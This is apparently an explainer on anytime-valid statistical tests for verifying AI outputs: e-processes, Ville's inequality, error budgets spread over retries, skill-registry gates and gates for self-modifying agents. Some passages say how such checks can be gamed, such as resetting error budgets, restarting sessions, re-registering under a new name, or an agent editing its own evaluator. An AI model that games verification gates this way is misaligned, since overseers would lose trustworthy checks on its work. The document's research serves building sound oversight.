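- An *e-process* is a nonnegative running score whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at every stopping time.

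Every test supermartingale is an e-process, because no stopping rule can raise its expected value above 1 when the candidate is wrong. But a series of e-values need not be an e-process. Suppose the score is 5 after a check that passes and 0 after one that fails, and the loop discards earlier results. If a wrong candidate passes each check with probability 0.2, its expected score at any given check is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so each score is a valid e-value. But a loop that stops at the first pass always stops with a score of 5. To prevent this, the score has to carry forward the results of earlier checks.

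The likelihood ratio is a test martingale. For a wrong candidate, the expected multiplier at each check is

f × s/f + (1 − f) × (1 − s)/(1 − f) = s + (1 − s) = 1.

In the running example, this is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1. Ramdas and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio is also the best bet for a gambler who knows both pass rates, because it maximises the average growth of log wealth.

Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, turns any such score into an acceptance rule. If the null is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this for a test supermartingale, let T be any number of checks, and let M be the score when it first reaches 1/α, or at check T if it has not reached 1/α by then.

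1. Each check multiplies the score by an amount whose expected value is at most 1, and the score stays put once it has reached 1/α. The expected value of M is therefore at most 1.
2. In every run where the score reaches 1/α within T checks, M is at least 1/α. In all other runs it is at least zero. The expected value of M is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α within T checks.
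3. Combining the two, that probability is at most α.

The bound is the same for every T, so it also holds when the loop can check forever. With α = 0.05, the loop can compute the score after every check and accept the first time it reaches 20.

The proof holds regardless of why the loop runs another check. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) shows that a user can multiply e-values from successive batches of data even if the result of the first batch determined whether there was a second. A user could stop checking a candidate at a score of 12, run new random tests a week later and continue from 12.

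This protection requires stronger evidence than a single significance test does. In an example with normally distributed data, a standard 5% test rejects the null at 1.96 standard errors for any sample size. One of the e-values that Grünwald and colleagues construct reaches 20 only at a threshold that rises with sample size, from 3.3 standard errors with 100 observations to 3.6 with 1,000.

### Betting when only a ceiling on f is available

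A betting test needs only a ceiling on f, not the exact values of s and f that the likelihood ratio uses. Chettupalli and Dingari use a version for checks that return scores between 0 and 1, which simplifies when each check ends in a pass or a fail. Before each check, the loop sets a bet λ between 0 and 1/f, where f is now the ceiling. A pass multiplies the running score by 1 + λ(1 − f), and a fail multiplies it by 1 − λf.

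If a wrong candidate's true probability of passing is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(p − f). This is at most 1 whenever p is at or below the ceiling f, so the score is a test supermartingale. The loop may change λ from check to check, as long as it sets each λ before seeing that check's result. The guarantee does not depend on s or on the exact value of p within this range.

The choice of bet determines how the loop weighs passes against fails. These are three options for a ceiling of 0.2:

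| Bet λ | A pass multiplies the score by | A fail multiplies it by | Straight passes needed | Passes needed after one early fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.375 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Accept impossible |

The middle row is the likelihood ratio from the running example, so Wald's test is one particular bet, and the best one if correct candidates pass 90% of the time (s = 0.9). If s is only 0.6, the middle bet needs at least 42 checks on average to reach 20, while the smaller bet needs at most 11 on average. If s is below 0.58, the middle bet loses value on average even for a correct candidate, so it may never reach 20. A bad guess about s can delay acceptance or leave correct candidates unaccepted, but it never raises the false-accept rate above α.

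A user who cannot choose between bets can split the starting dollar, for example by putting half on λ = 2 and half on λ = 4.375. The overall score is the sum of the two halves. Polson and colleagues explain that averages of valid scores are also valid. With this split, the score is 13.5 after two straight passes and 54 after three, so the loop accepts after the third. Chettupalli and Dingari recommend a mixture of many bets for their registry because how much a skill will help is not known in advance.

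In their simulations, this mixture admitted no more than 3.5% of useless skills in any set-up where its assumptions held. With each test tuned to detect 80% of skills that raise the pass rate by ten percentage points, the mixture needed an average of 148 variants for such a skill and 227 for a useless one, while a fixed-size test needed 137 for either. At 95% power, the mixture needed fewer variants than the fixed-size test for helpful skills, an average of 167 compared with 239, because a clear result could end the exam early.

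The guarantee fails if the ceiling is too low. If wrong candidates really pass 30% of checks, the middle bet has an expected multiplier of 1.44, and the chance of a false accept from two straight passes alone is 9%. Chettupalli and Dingari found a similar failure in their registry. In one set-up, the scores without the skill came from an old run, and the provider had since improved its model. The improvement looked like an effect of the skill, so every test, including those that allow repeated looks, admitted 65% to 99% of useless skills.

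The ceiling must also hold given the earlier results, not just on average. Chettupalli and Dingari describe an exam in which one coin flip decides whether every result favours the skill or every result counts against it. The average effect is zero, but half of all exams produce only good results. A modest bet that grows by 25% with each good result reaches 20 after 14 of them, so the registry admits a useless skill half the time. Rerunning a deterministic test suite on the same program creates the same problem.

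### Giving up on a candidate early

Under Ville's inequality, a wrong candidate's score has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, even if the loop checks the candidate forever. Stopping early can only prevent the score from reaching 1/α, so the loop can abandon a candidate for any reason, such as a low score, a limited budget or a hunch, and the bound on false accepts still holds.

In the running example, a loop that never abandons a candidate accepts a wrong one with probability 4.4%. Abandoning at L = 0.1 reduces this to 4.3%, but the loop then loses 3% of correct candidates, all of which would otherwise reach 20 eventually. Abandoning also prevents the loop from running forever on a wrong candidate that never reaches 20.

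A user who wants to limit the loss of correct candidates needs to know something about s, because a low score does not by itself show that a candidate is wrong. As Chugg and colleagues point out, a gambler who never risks anything never makes money, even when the null is false. Wald's test can hold the abandonment of correct candidates to 10% because the inverse of its likelihood ratio is a valid score against the hypothesis that the candidate is correct and passes with probability s.

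To stop testing useless skills early, Chettupalli and Dingari run a second bet against the hypothesis that the skill helps by at least a certain margin. They set the margin at five percentage points because they found that a bet against any benefit at all almost never ends the exam of a skill with exactly zero effect, which then runs to the cap of 600 variants. In trials with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the gate admitted two helpful skills after 28 and 52 variants. It took 186 to 209 variants to abandon placebos and a skill that contained leaked answers, so most of the checking can go to bad candidates even with early abandonment.

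The loop must start each new candidate with a new score but never reset the score of a candidate it has already checked. If it returned the score to 1 after every fail, it would accept a candidate at the first two passes in a row, which happens within ten checks for 27% of wrong candidates and eventually for all of them.

### When the model can adapt its answers

In some checks, the model that produced the candidate also answers questions about it and can adapt its answers to the verifier's earlier questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show that the betting argument still works in this case. In an interactive proof, a concept from theoretical computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time.

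The example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, each draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. Whatever the model says, it cannot change the draw or the records, so a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

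People also make mistakes. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error budget, and rejects it if a check fails or the planned rounds run out first. For a false claim, the expected multiplier is at most q̄ × 1/q̄ = 1, whatever has happened before, so the score is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

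When q̄ = 0.2, this is the bet with λ = 5. Two passes raise the score to 25, and one fail reduces it to zero. If q is 0.2 but the person errs in up to 5% of checks, q̄ rises to 0.24. Two passes then raise the score to only 17.4, so the review needs a third pass.

Rejecting a candidate at its first failed check works well when correct work almost always passes. In the running example, this rule would accept only 81% of correct candidates. Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a true claim is accepted. The bound is the chance that the model answers adequately times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all rounds.

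The rule's practicality depends on how much information each check provides. One way to check a claimed matrix product is to multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks limit the false-accept probability to 3.3% and accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. By contrast, for a schedule with 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, each pass raises the score by less than 1%, so the organiser needs more than 300 passes.

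The organiser may want to follow up on suspicious answers instead of always drawing at random, but the model's answers can influence those follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues solve this by using the random check with a fixed probability in each round and assuming that the follow-ups catch nothing. If the random check would catch a false claim 80% of the time and the organiser uses it in a random half of the rounds, q rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Without human error, the review then needs six straight passes instead of two.

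The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The claim is either true or false, and it stays fixed during the review, as do the records.
- The person sets q before each round, and it holds after every possible dialogue, for every strategy the model might use.
- The chance of a human error stays below its limit in every round, even if the model presents accurate information in a confusing way. An average error rate across people or tasks is not enough.
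- The person follows the acceptance rule and does not accept a claim because the argument sounds convincing.

Zhang and colleagues do not provide a way to obtain q from an open-ended conversation, and their experiments show why an ordinary dialogue cannot replace it. In these experiments, a second language model acted as the verifier and decided when to accept. On 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without a revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 4.5, so an accept was as informative as a pass in the running example. With the same pair of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the verifier accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, so an accept was, if anything, slight evidence that the answer was wrong. A loop that used the ratio of 4.5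 on the harder questions would build up a high score from checks that gave no evidence of correctness.

The theorem also covers only one review of one claim. If the model revises its answer after a rejection, the revised answer needs a new review. Zhang and colleagues state that their result does not control the error over repeated cycles of revision and review, and a retry loop consists of such cycles.

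## Spending an error budget across candidates

The loop can extend the single-candidate guarantee to a whole run by dividing its error budget among the candidates, with smaller shares for later ones. Restarting the test at the full level for each candidate does not extend the guarantee to the run.

### Restarting the same test

Suppose the loop runs the SPRT on each new candidate with the same threshold of 20. Whatever happened earlier, a wrong candidate has at most an α chance of being accepted, so the probability of getting through n wrong candidates without accepting any is at least (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. Summing these probabilities over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives the mean number of wrong candidates up to and including the first false accept, which is therefore at least 1/α, or 20 for a budget of 0.05.

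Even if the first false accept takes 20 candidates on average, it can come much earlier. In the running example, the SPRT accepts 4.3% of wrong candidates, so when every candidate is wrong, that average is 23. But half of all runs make a false accept within 16 candidates, and 99% within 100. As with any fixed pass mark, a false accept is eventually certain if the agent keeps retrying.

Restarted tests have long been used in change detection, where an inspector watches readings from a machine that may go wrong at an unknown moment. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Gary Lorden (1971) studied a rule that starts a new test at every reading and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. He proved that if each test has at most an α chance of ever rejecting while the machine is fine, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α.

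Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo extended this idea to e-processes with e-detectors. An e-detector adds up e-processes, one for each starting point, and raises the alarm when the sum reaches 1/α. While the machine is fine, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1 at the alarm, so their expected sum is at most the mean number started by then. The sum is at least 1/α at the alarm, so that mean number is at least 1/α.

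This kind of guarantee suits a factory, where a false alarm leads to an inspection and production then resumes. In a retry loop, the first false accept ends the run and delivers incorrect work, so the user needs a limit on the probability that a false accept ever happens.

### Dividing the budget

To get such a limit, the loop tests candidate t at its own level α<sub>t</sub>, which it sets before the candidate's first check. The levels must add up to at most α. One choice is

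α<sub>t</sub> = 6α / (π²t²),

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If the loop uses a likelihood ratio or another e-process, candidate t needs a score of 1/α<sub>t</sub>. With α = 0.05 this is 33 for the first candidate, 132 for the second and 3,290 for the tenth.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the three-step proof as Proposition E.2, for an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to replace itself with a new version. For a retry loop, let B<sub>t</sub> be the event that candidate t is wrong and the loop accepts it.

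1. Given any history before candidate t, the probability of B<sub>t</sub> is at most α<sub>t</sub>. Ville's inequality, applied to that candidate's own checks, guarantees this.
2. Averaging over all possible histories, the overall probability of B<sub>t</sub> is also at most α<sub>t</sub>.
3. The probability that at least one of the events B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>, … occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is at most α.

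Lu states the proposition for a run with a maximum number of attempts and then extends it to endless runs with the levels α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove a version for endless runs in which the levels may depend on the history. A loop may therefore give a promising candidate a larger share of α, as long as it sets that share before the candidate's checks begin and the shares never total more than α.

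The proof does not require the candidates to be independent, so the agent can read every verdict and error message and write its next candidate in response. However, Step 1 does require the ceiling on f to hold for the new candidate given the whole history, which may fail if the loop reuses tests the agent has already learned about.

Wu and colleagues require the system to reserve each test's share of the error budget before it has any results, to count failed and interrupted tests, and never to reset the count after a restart. If a user closes a failed session and opens another on the same task with t back at 1, the budget doubles to 10%.

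### How this differs from spending in clinical trials

The term *alpha-spending* comes from clinical trials, where researchers divide the error budget over repeated looks at one hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect". In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which is 1.58% for five equally spaced looks and an overall error of 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design is much stricter early on, with thresholds that rise from about 0.0005% at the first look to 4.1% at the fifth. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need to fix the number and timing of looks. With their method, researchers choose in advance how much of the budget to spend by the time a given fraction of the data is in.

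Pocock's five thresholds add up to 7.9%, but the overall error is only 5%. Each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so false positives at different looks tend to occur in the same trials. They don't cluster this way when a loop tests different candidates with fresh checks. If a loop tested five independent wrong candidates at 1.58% each, the probability of a false accept would be 7.7%.

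A retry loop with e-processes uses up error budget only when it moves to a new candidate, because Ville's inequality already covers repeated looks at the same candidate.

### What it costs in the running example

The simplest way to meet a stricter level is to require more passes in a row. Candidate t then needs k straight passes, where k is the smallest number such that 0.2<sup>k</sup> ≤ α<sub>t</sub>. The table compares this with an SPRT that never rejects a candidate.

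| Candidate | Level | Straight passes needed | Correct candidate gets through | Score needed in the SPRT | SPRT's average checks for a correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3 | 73% | 33 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 6 | 53% | 3,290 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 8 | 43% | 329,000 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 11 | 31% | 33 million | 15.7 |

As the loop requires more passes, fewer correct candidates get through. Whether it still finds one eventually depends on s and f. Candidate t needs about 2 log t / log(1/f) passes, plus a constant, so a correct one gets through with a probability roughly proportional to

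t<sup>−2 log(1/s) / log(1/f)</sup>.

These probabilities have an infinite sum if the power of t in them falls no faster than 1/t, which happens when s² is at least f. If the agent's chance of producing a correct candidate also never drops below some fixed positive value, the loop is certain to accept something eventually. In the running example, s² is 0.81 and f is 0.2, so the condition holds easily.

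A verifier that rejects most correct work can violate the condition. With s = 0.4 and f = 0.2, for example, s² is only 0.16. Even if every candidate were correct, the loop would have only a 48% chance of ever accepting one.

An SPRT avoids this problem because a candidate can fail a check and still be accepted. With the lower threshold of 0.1 used earlier, it rejects at most 10% of correct candidates, however late they come. Later candidates need more checks, however. The required log score grows by 2 log t, and a correct candidate gains 1.15 per check on average, so a tenfold increase in t adds about four checks.

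Most checks still go to wrong candidates. An agent that gets 1% of attempts right produces its first correct candidate at attempt 100 on average. The SPRT needs just under three checks to abandon a typical wrong candidate, so it runs about 270 checks on the first 99 candidates and about 12 on the correct one. With the SPRT, at least 95% of this agent's runs end with a correct output. Under the fixed three-check rule, more than half of its accepted outputs were wrong.

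The SPRT keeps its power only if the loop can run the extra checks. If a user allows at most ten checks per candidate, the highest possible score is 4.5<sup>10</sup>, about 3.4 million. From the 322nd candidate on, the loop requires a higher score than that, so it can't accept any candidate, however good.

Wu and colleagues measured the same loss of power in a simulated test with at most 512 observations. The power to detect a small real improvement fell from 28.7% at a significance level of 5% to 4.6% at the level their schedule assigns to the tenth test. They also calculated that no test with so few observations could have more than 14.6% power at that level.

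### Retry caps and other schedules

A user who caps the run at M candidates can give each one an equal share of the error budget, α/M. The loop must abstain if all M fail. The next table shows how many consecutive passes the running example needs under several schedules.

| Schedule | Candidate 1 | Candidate 10 | Candidate 100 | Candidate 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, cap of 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Stopped |
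| Shares proportional to 1/t, cap of 100 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Stopped |
| α / (t(t + 1)), no cap | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 6α / (π²t²), no cap | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| α / 2<sup>t</sup>, no cap | 3 | 7 | 45 | 433 |

Equal shares make the first candidate as hard to accept as the last, which is wasteful if the agent usually succeeds early. The second and third schedules come from Wu and colleagues. Shares proportional to 1/t make late candidates almost as easy to accept as equal shares do, but they require a cap on the number of candidates because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Halving the level with each candidate is valid for endless runs but quickly becomes impractical, since the number of checks grows in proportion to t instead of log t.

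Lu calculates how many checks each candidate needs in a run capped at M candidates, using a cruder test that takes a majority vote of N independent checks. If wrong candidates pass each check at most a third of the time, an odd N of at least 18 log(M/α) keeps the total false-accept probability within α. With α = 0.05, this gives 97 checks per candidate for a cap of 10 and 179 for a cap of 1,000. These numbers are high partly because the bound is loose and partly because the vote always uses all N checks, even when the first few give a clear result.

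The error bound holds only if the cap on candidates stays fixed. If the first 100 candidates fail and the user allows another 100 at the same level, the bound on the false-accept probability doubles from 5% to 10%, and it keeps rising with each extension. Someone who expects to be tempted to extend the cap is better off choosing an uncapped schedule from the start.

The loop can also run fewer formal tests by screening candidates first. Wu and colleagues let their system screen proposals with a quick check and charge the error budget only when a formal test begins. In the running example, a one-check screen would remove 80% of wrong candidates, so the 100th candidate would face roughly the 21st formal test. If correct, it would need about 9 checks after the screen, instead of about 12 without it. The screen would also reject 10% of correct candidates, and its result cannot count toward the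 formal score. Every candidate that reaches the formal test has passed the screen, so counting that pass would raise the starting score of every wrong candidate tested.

### Resubmission in a skill registry

Chettupalli and Dingari faced this problem in their registry of agent skills, where an author can edit and resubmit a skill that fails its exam. The author corresponds to the agent in a retry loop, each version to a candidate, and the exam to the verifier. The researchers call all the versions of one skill its *lineage*.

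Their gate first makes sure that every exam uses fresh tests:

1. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill, so the author can no longer change it.
2. The examiner commits to the exam's rules and to a secret number.
3. A public source then publishes a random number that nobody could have known earlier. This number and the secret together determine the task variants.

The author therefore cannot tailor the skill to the exam, and the examiner cannot pick variants to favor a particular result. After the exam, the registry publishes the records so anyone can recompute the decision.

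The gate then runs the betting test described earlier, at a level that falls with each resubmission. The k-th exam in a lineage gets a share of α proportional to 1/k<sup>1.6</sup>, so the first exam's level is 2.2% when α is 5%. Every exam the examiner has committed to counts, even if nobody finishes it, so an author cannot abort a bad exam and try again at the same level. Once the registry has admitted a version, the next one has to improve on it.

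In simulations, Chettupalli and Dingari resubmitted a useless skill up to 20 times. When every exam used the same level, the gate admitted the skill within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time. Lineage spending reduced the 20-attempt rate to 2.4%. A registry that kept rechecking a 95% confidence interval admitted the skill within 20 attempts 98.1% of the time. A constant 2.7% chance of admission per exam would produce the 42.4% rate, so a test can stay well within its 5% limit on each exam and still have a high chance of admitting a useless skill over a lineage.

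Trials with live models show that honest authors can still get a skill admitted on a second attempt. The researchers entered three published skills by other people, each as the second version in a lineage that began with a placebo. Although the level had fallen to 0.72%, the gate admitted all three with both models tested, after 11 to 72 variants. The researchers also resubmitted another placebo five times, and the gate refused it every time. But with Claude Haiku 5.5, results with and without this placebo were identical on every variant, so any gate would have refused it. The evidence that spending the error budget stops repeated resubmission from succeeding comes from the proof and the simulations.

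The protection depends on recognising a resubmission. The registry links versions by author, type of task and similarity, and an author who returns under a new name starts again at the first level. Chettupalli and Dingari leave this problem to identity checks or deposits, because no statistical rule can detect the change of name.

### The entropy bound

Lineage spending makes a helpful skill harder to admit if it comes after failed versions. Chettupalli and Dingari calculated how much this must disadvantage an honest author. Suppose the first helpful version arrives at attempt k with probability π<sub>k</sub>, and the gate gives exam k the level αq<sub>k</sub>, where the shares q<sub>k</sub> add up to at most 1.

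An exam at level a needs at least about log(1/a)/K variants on average to admit a helpful skill, where K is the average information per variant. In the running example, K is the 1.15 that a correct candidate gains per check. The helpful version's exam therefore costs about

(log(1/α) + log(1/q<sub>k</sub>)) / K

if it comes at attempt k. The first term is the cost of a single exam at the full level, and the second is the extra cost of protecting against resubmission. Averaged over the possible values of k, the extra cost is

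(H(π) + KL(π‖q)) / K.

H(π), the *entropy*, is the sum of π<sub>k</sub> log(1/π<sub>k</sub>) and measures how unpredictable the number of attempts is. KL(π‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the sum of π<sub>k</sub> log(π<sub>k</sub>/q<sub>k</sub>) and measures how badly the schedule matches the real attempt counts. It is never negative and is zero when q equals π.

The entropy term is a lower bound on the overhead, up to small constants. A gate attains this bound by dividing its error budget among attempts in proportion to how often authors succeed at each one. If authors always needed exactly four attempts, the entropy would be zero and the gate could spend its whole budget on the fourth exam.

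The same formula applies to retries in the running example. Suppose each attempt has the same probability of being correct, and the first correct candidate comes after an average of 3 or 100 attempts. The table shows approximately how many more checks that candidate needs than it would in a single test at the full level.

| Schedule | Average of 3 attempts | Average of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
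| Matched to the attempt counts | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 6 / (π²t²) | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 1 / 2<sup>t</sup> | 1.8 | 60 |

The choice of schedule barely matters for the stronger agent. For the weaker agent, the halving schedule needs about 55 more checks than the matched schedule, while the 6/(π²t²) schedule needs fewer than three more. A schedule that falls slowly is therefore the better choice when the user does not know how many attempts a task will take.

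Skill exams need more variants because each variant provides much less information. For the median helpful skill in SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills, K is 0.061, and an exam at the full 5% level takes about 49 variants. If authors need three attempts on average, with the same chance of success each time, the entropy bound adds 31.4 variants and the registry's actual schedule adds 35.4. An author who succeeds on the first attempt still needs 13.6 extra variants, because the first exam cannot use the whole error budget.

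Because the shares must have a finite sum, no single schedule keeps the overhead low at every attempt. For infinitely many values of k, the overhead exceeds (log k + log log k)/K. A registry can do better if it knows something about its authors. For example, if nobody makes more than 20 attempts, equal shares limit the mismatch term to log 20, or 3.0, compared with a worst case of 5.6 under the registry's own schedule.

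A registry can also learn the schedule from earlier lineages. In a simulation with an average of three attempts, the mismatch term fell from 1.09 with no past data to 0.12 after 100 lineages. An author who floods the registry with fake lineages can distort the learned schedule and make admission harder for other authors, but the false-admission guarantee still holds because the shares add up to 1.

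The bound counts only the variants used in the helpful version's exam, although the failed versions often use more. In one simulation with an average of three attempts, the failed versions used 758 variants per lineage, compared with 470 for the helpful version. The bound also assumes that the gate sets each exam's rules in advance and carries no evidence from one version to the next. A gate that carries evidence forward might need fewer variants.

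The extra burden may also disappear when another rule is stricter. The registry separately limits the share of useless skills among all those it admits. After the first 50 exams, this limit set the level more than 99% of the time, so lineage spending added almost no burden.

### Gates for self-modifying agents

The same accounting applies to agents that change their own code, prompts or training. Each proposed change is a candidate, and a false accept means adopting a change that does not help. Unlike a retry loop, such an agent keeps proposing changes after it accepts one, so the budget has to cover every change it will ever adopt.

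Wu and colleagues start from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for learning systems, so Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. Running the k-th test at significance level α/(k(k + 1)) keeps the probability of ever adopting a useless or harmful change at or below α. The agent must not be able to edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used.

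In each of 2,000 runs of one experiment, an agent tuned a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When the agent adopted every change that looked good on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the spending rule, no runs did, and the final program solved 77.7% of tasks instead of 75.8%, but the rule required 8.9 times as many evaluations. However, testing every change at a constant 5% level also produced no errors, with slightly fewer evaluations than the spending rule.

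A second, synthetic experiment did find a difference between the two rules. A constant 5% level led to at least one bad adoption in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the spending rule. Almost all the errors that spending prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect, and the spending rule also missed more real improvements. In one setting it adopted 5.03 helpful changes per run instead of 5.36 and used 20% more evaluations. A run of 40 rounds is too short for a constant level to do much damage here, so spending could help only a little. In a retry loop, where a false accept delivers wrong work, preventing even a few errors may matter more.

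*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to guarantee a minimum total gain. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The paper's rule adopts a change only if its estimated gain on tasks the agent used to fail outweighs its possible losses on tasks the agent used to solve, after an allowance for sampling error. Each adopted change k has a lower bound Δ<sub>k</sub> on its gain, and this bound is wrong with probability at most β<sub>k</sub>. If the β<sub>k</sub> add up to at most 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the Δ<sub>k</sub>. As in the retry loop, later changes may depend on earlier ones, but the comparison data must be refreshed after each adoption.

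*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a spending gate to a larger system for agents that edit their own harness. The k-th edit gets an error level proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), which falls more slowly than 1/k², and the system keeps its old harness when the evidence is unclear. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent's proposals exploit weaknesses in the gate, or when an edit changes the data later used to judge it. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding trials because it took too long to run. Two strong models solved four and five more tasks out of 52 in those trials, but these gains don't show whether the gate works.

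## Pooling evidence across attempts on one task

Under the spending rules, every new candidate starts with no evidence and faces a higher threshold than the last, even if the agent has changed only one line. Cho and Sun's release wrapper, published in May 2026, instead keeps one running total of evidence for the whole task, updates it after every attempt, and releases the current candidate when the total reaches 1/α. This threshold stays the same however many attempts the agent makes. But the null hypothesis becomes "this task is infeasible", and the guarantee depends on an assumption about how wrong candidates score.

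### How the wrapper turns scores into evidence

The wrapper needs only the verifier's score for each candidate. A raw score is hard to interpret, because passing 80% of the tests may be impressive on one task and easy on another. The wrapper therefore compares each score with the scores of known failures, which the user collects in advance:

1. Run the agent on calibration tasks and record the verifier's score for each candidate.
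2. Use a stronger judge, such as a larger hidden test suite, to identify the wrong candidates.
3. Keep the highest-scoring wrong candidates. Their n scores form the *reference pool*, which stays fixed from then on.

During a run, the evidence E starts at 1. After each attempt, the wrapper does the following:

1. It counts the pool scores at or above the new score and computes p = (1 + count)/(n + 1). This p-value is small when few known failures scored as well.
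2. It multiplies E by f(p). The betting function f never increases as p grows, and its average over all p between 0 and 1 is at most 1.
3. It releases the candidate if E is at least 1/α. Otherwise the agent tries again, and the wrapper abstains if the attempts run out.

In Cho and Sun's main experiment, the score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and the pool held 170 failures. The betting function was a constant times p<sup>−0.7</sup>, with p<sup>−0.7</sup> capped. Their reported values correspond to a constant of 0.406 and a cap of 10.

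| Visible tests passed | Pool scores at least as high | p-value | Evidence multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 24 | 0.146 | 1.56 |
| 29 of 30 | 36 | 0.216 | 1.19 |
| 26 of 30 | 50 | 0.298 | 0.95 |
| No more than the lowest pool score | 170 | 1 | 0.41 |

Even a perfect score is weak evidence here, because 24 wrong programs in the pool also passed every visible test. At α = 0.10 the wrapper needs a total of 10, so it can't release anything before the sixth attempt, even if all six programs are perfect.

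### The assumption that replaces exchangeability

Conformal prediction, a family of calibration methods, is based on ranking a new score among old ones. If the new score and the pool scores were exchangeable, every rank would be equally likely and the p-value would be valid. Scores from a retry loop generally are not exchangeable.

Even exchangeability would not be enough, because the wrapper multiplies results that all depend on the same pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that p-values computed against one reused calibration set are positively dependent. If the set happens to contain unusually low scores, the p-values all tend to be small.

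For example, suppose the pool contains a single score, and the evidence doubles when a new score beats it and drops to zero otherwise. Each bet is fair by itself, since a new score beats the pool score half the time. But after five new scores, the pool score is the lowest of the six with probability 1/6. In that case all five bets win and the evidence reaches 32, so a rule with a threshold of 20 makes a false release at least 17% of the time instead of at most 5%.

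Cho and Sun replace exchangeability with a one-sided condition, *failure-side calibration dominance*. On an infeasible task, the probability that the next candidate scores s or more must not exceed the share of the pool that scores s or more. This must hold at every attempt, for any history, for every s, and for the actual pool in use.

With the pool above, p is 0.146 or less only if the candidate passes all 30 tests. By the assumption, this has probability at most 24/170, or 0.141. The same argument works for every other value, so the p-value is valid given the history. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, so the running product is an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever releasing on an infeasible task to α.

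The condition doesn't require a model of how scores change during a run, and it allows wrong candidates to score much worse than the pool. But because the pool has no scores above its maximum, the condition forbids such scores on an infeasible task. If the best failure in the pool scored 0.93, a single wrong candidate scoring 0.94 would violate the condition. Cho and Sun's pool avoids this problem only because it contains perfect scores.

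Keeping too many low-scoring failures in the pool makes ordinary scores look exceptional, while keeping only the best failures makes release very slow. Cho and Sun compared several pools on separate tasks and kept the top 55% of failures, the largest pool whose p-values passed their validity check.

### Results on coding tasks

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote ten programs per task from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems. The wrapper received the results of 30 visible tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Cho and Sun held back 178 tasks for the final evaluation. They counted the 148 tasks with at least one correct program as feasible and the other 30 as infeasible, although an eleventh attempt might have solved some of those 30.

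They compared the wrapper with three other rules:

- The entropy rule releases a program when the model's average uncertainty about its own next words falls below a set level.
- The stability rule releases when two successive scores differ by at most one test and the latest is at least 0.8.
- The one-step rule uses the wrapper's p-values but releases as soon as one of them is α or less.

| Rule | Releases on 30 infeasible tasks | Releases on 148 feasible tasks | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average attempt at release, feasible tasks |
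|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 23 | 116 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Stability | 7 | 138 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One-step, α = 0.20 | 2 | 147 | 4 | 1.4 |
| One-step, α = 0.10 or 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Wrapper, α = 0.20 | 1 | 119 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Wrapper, α = 0.10 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 6.3 |
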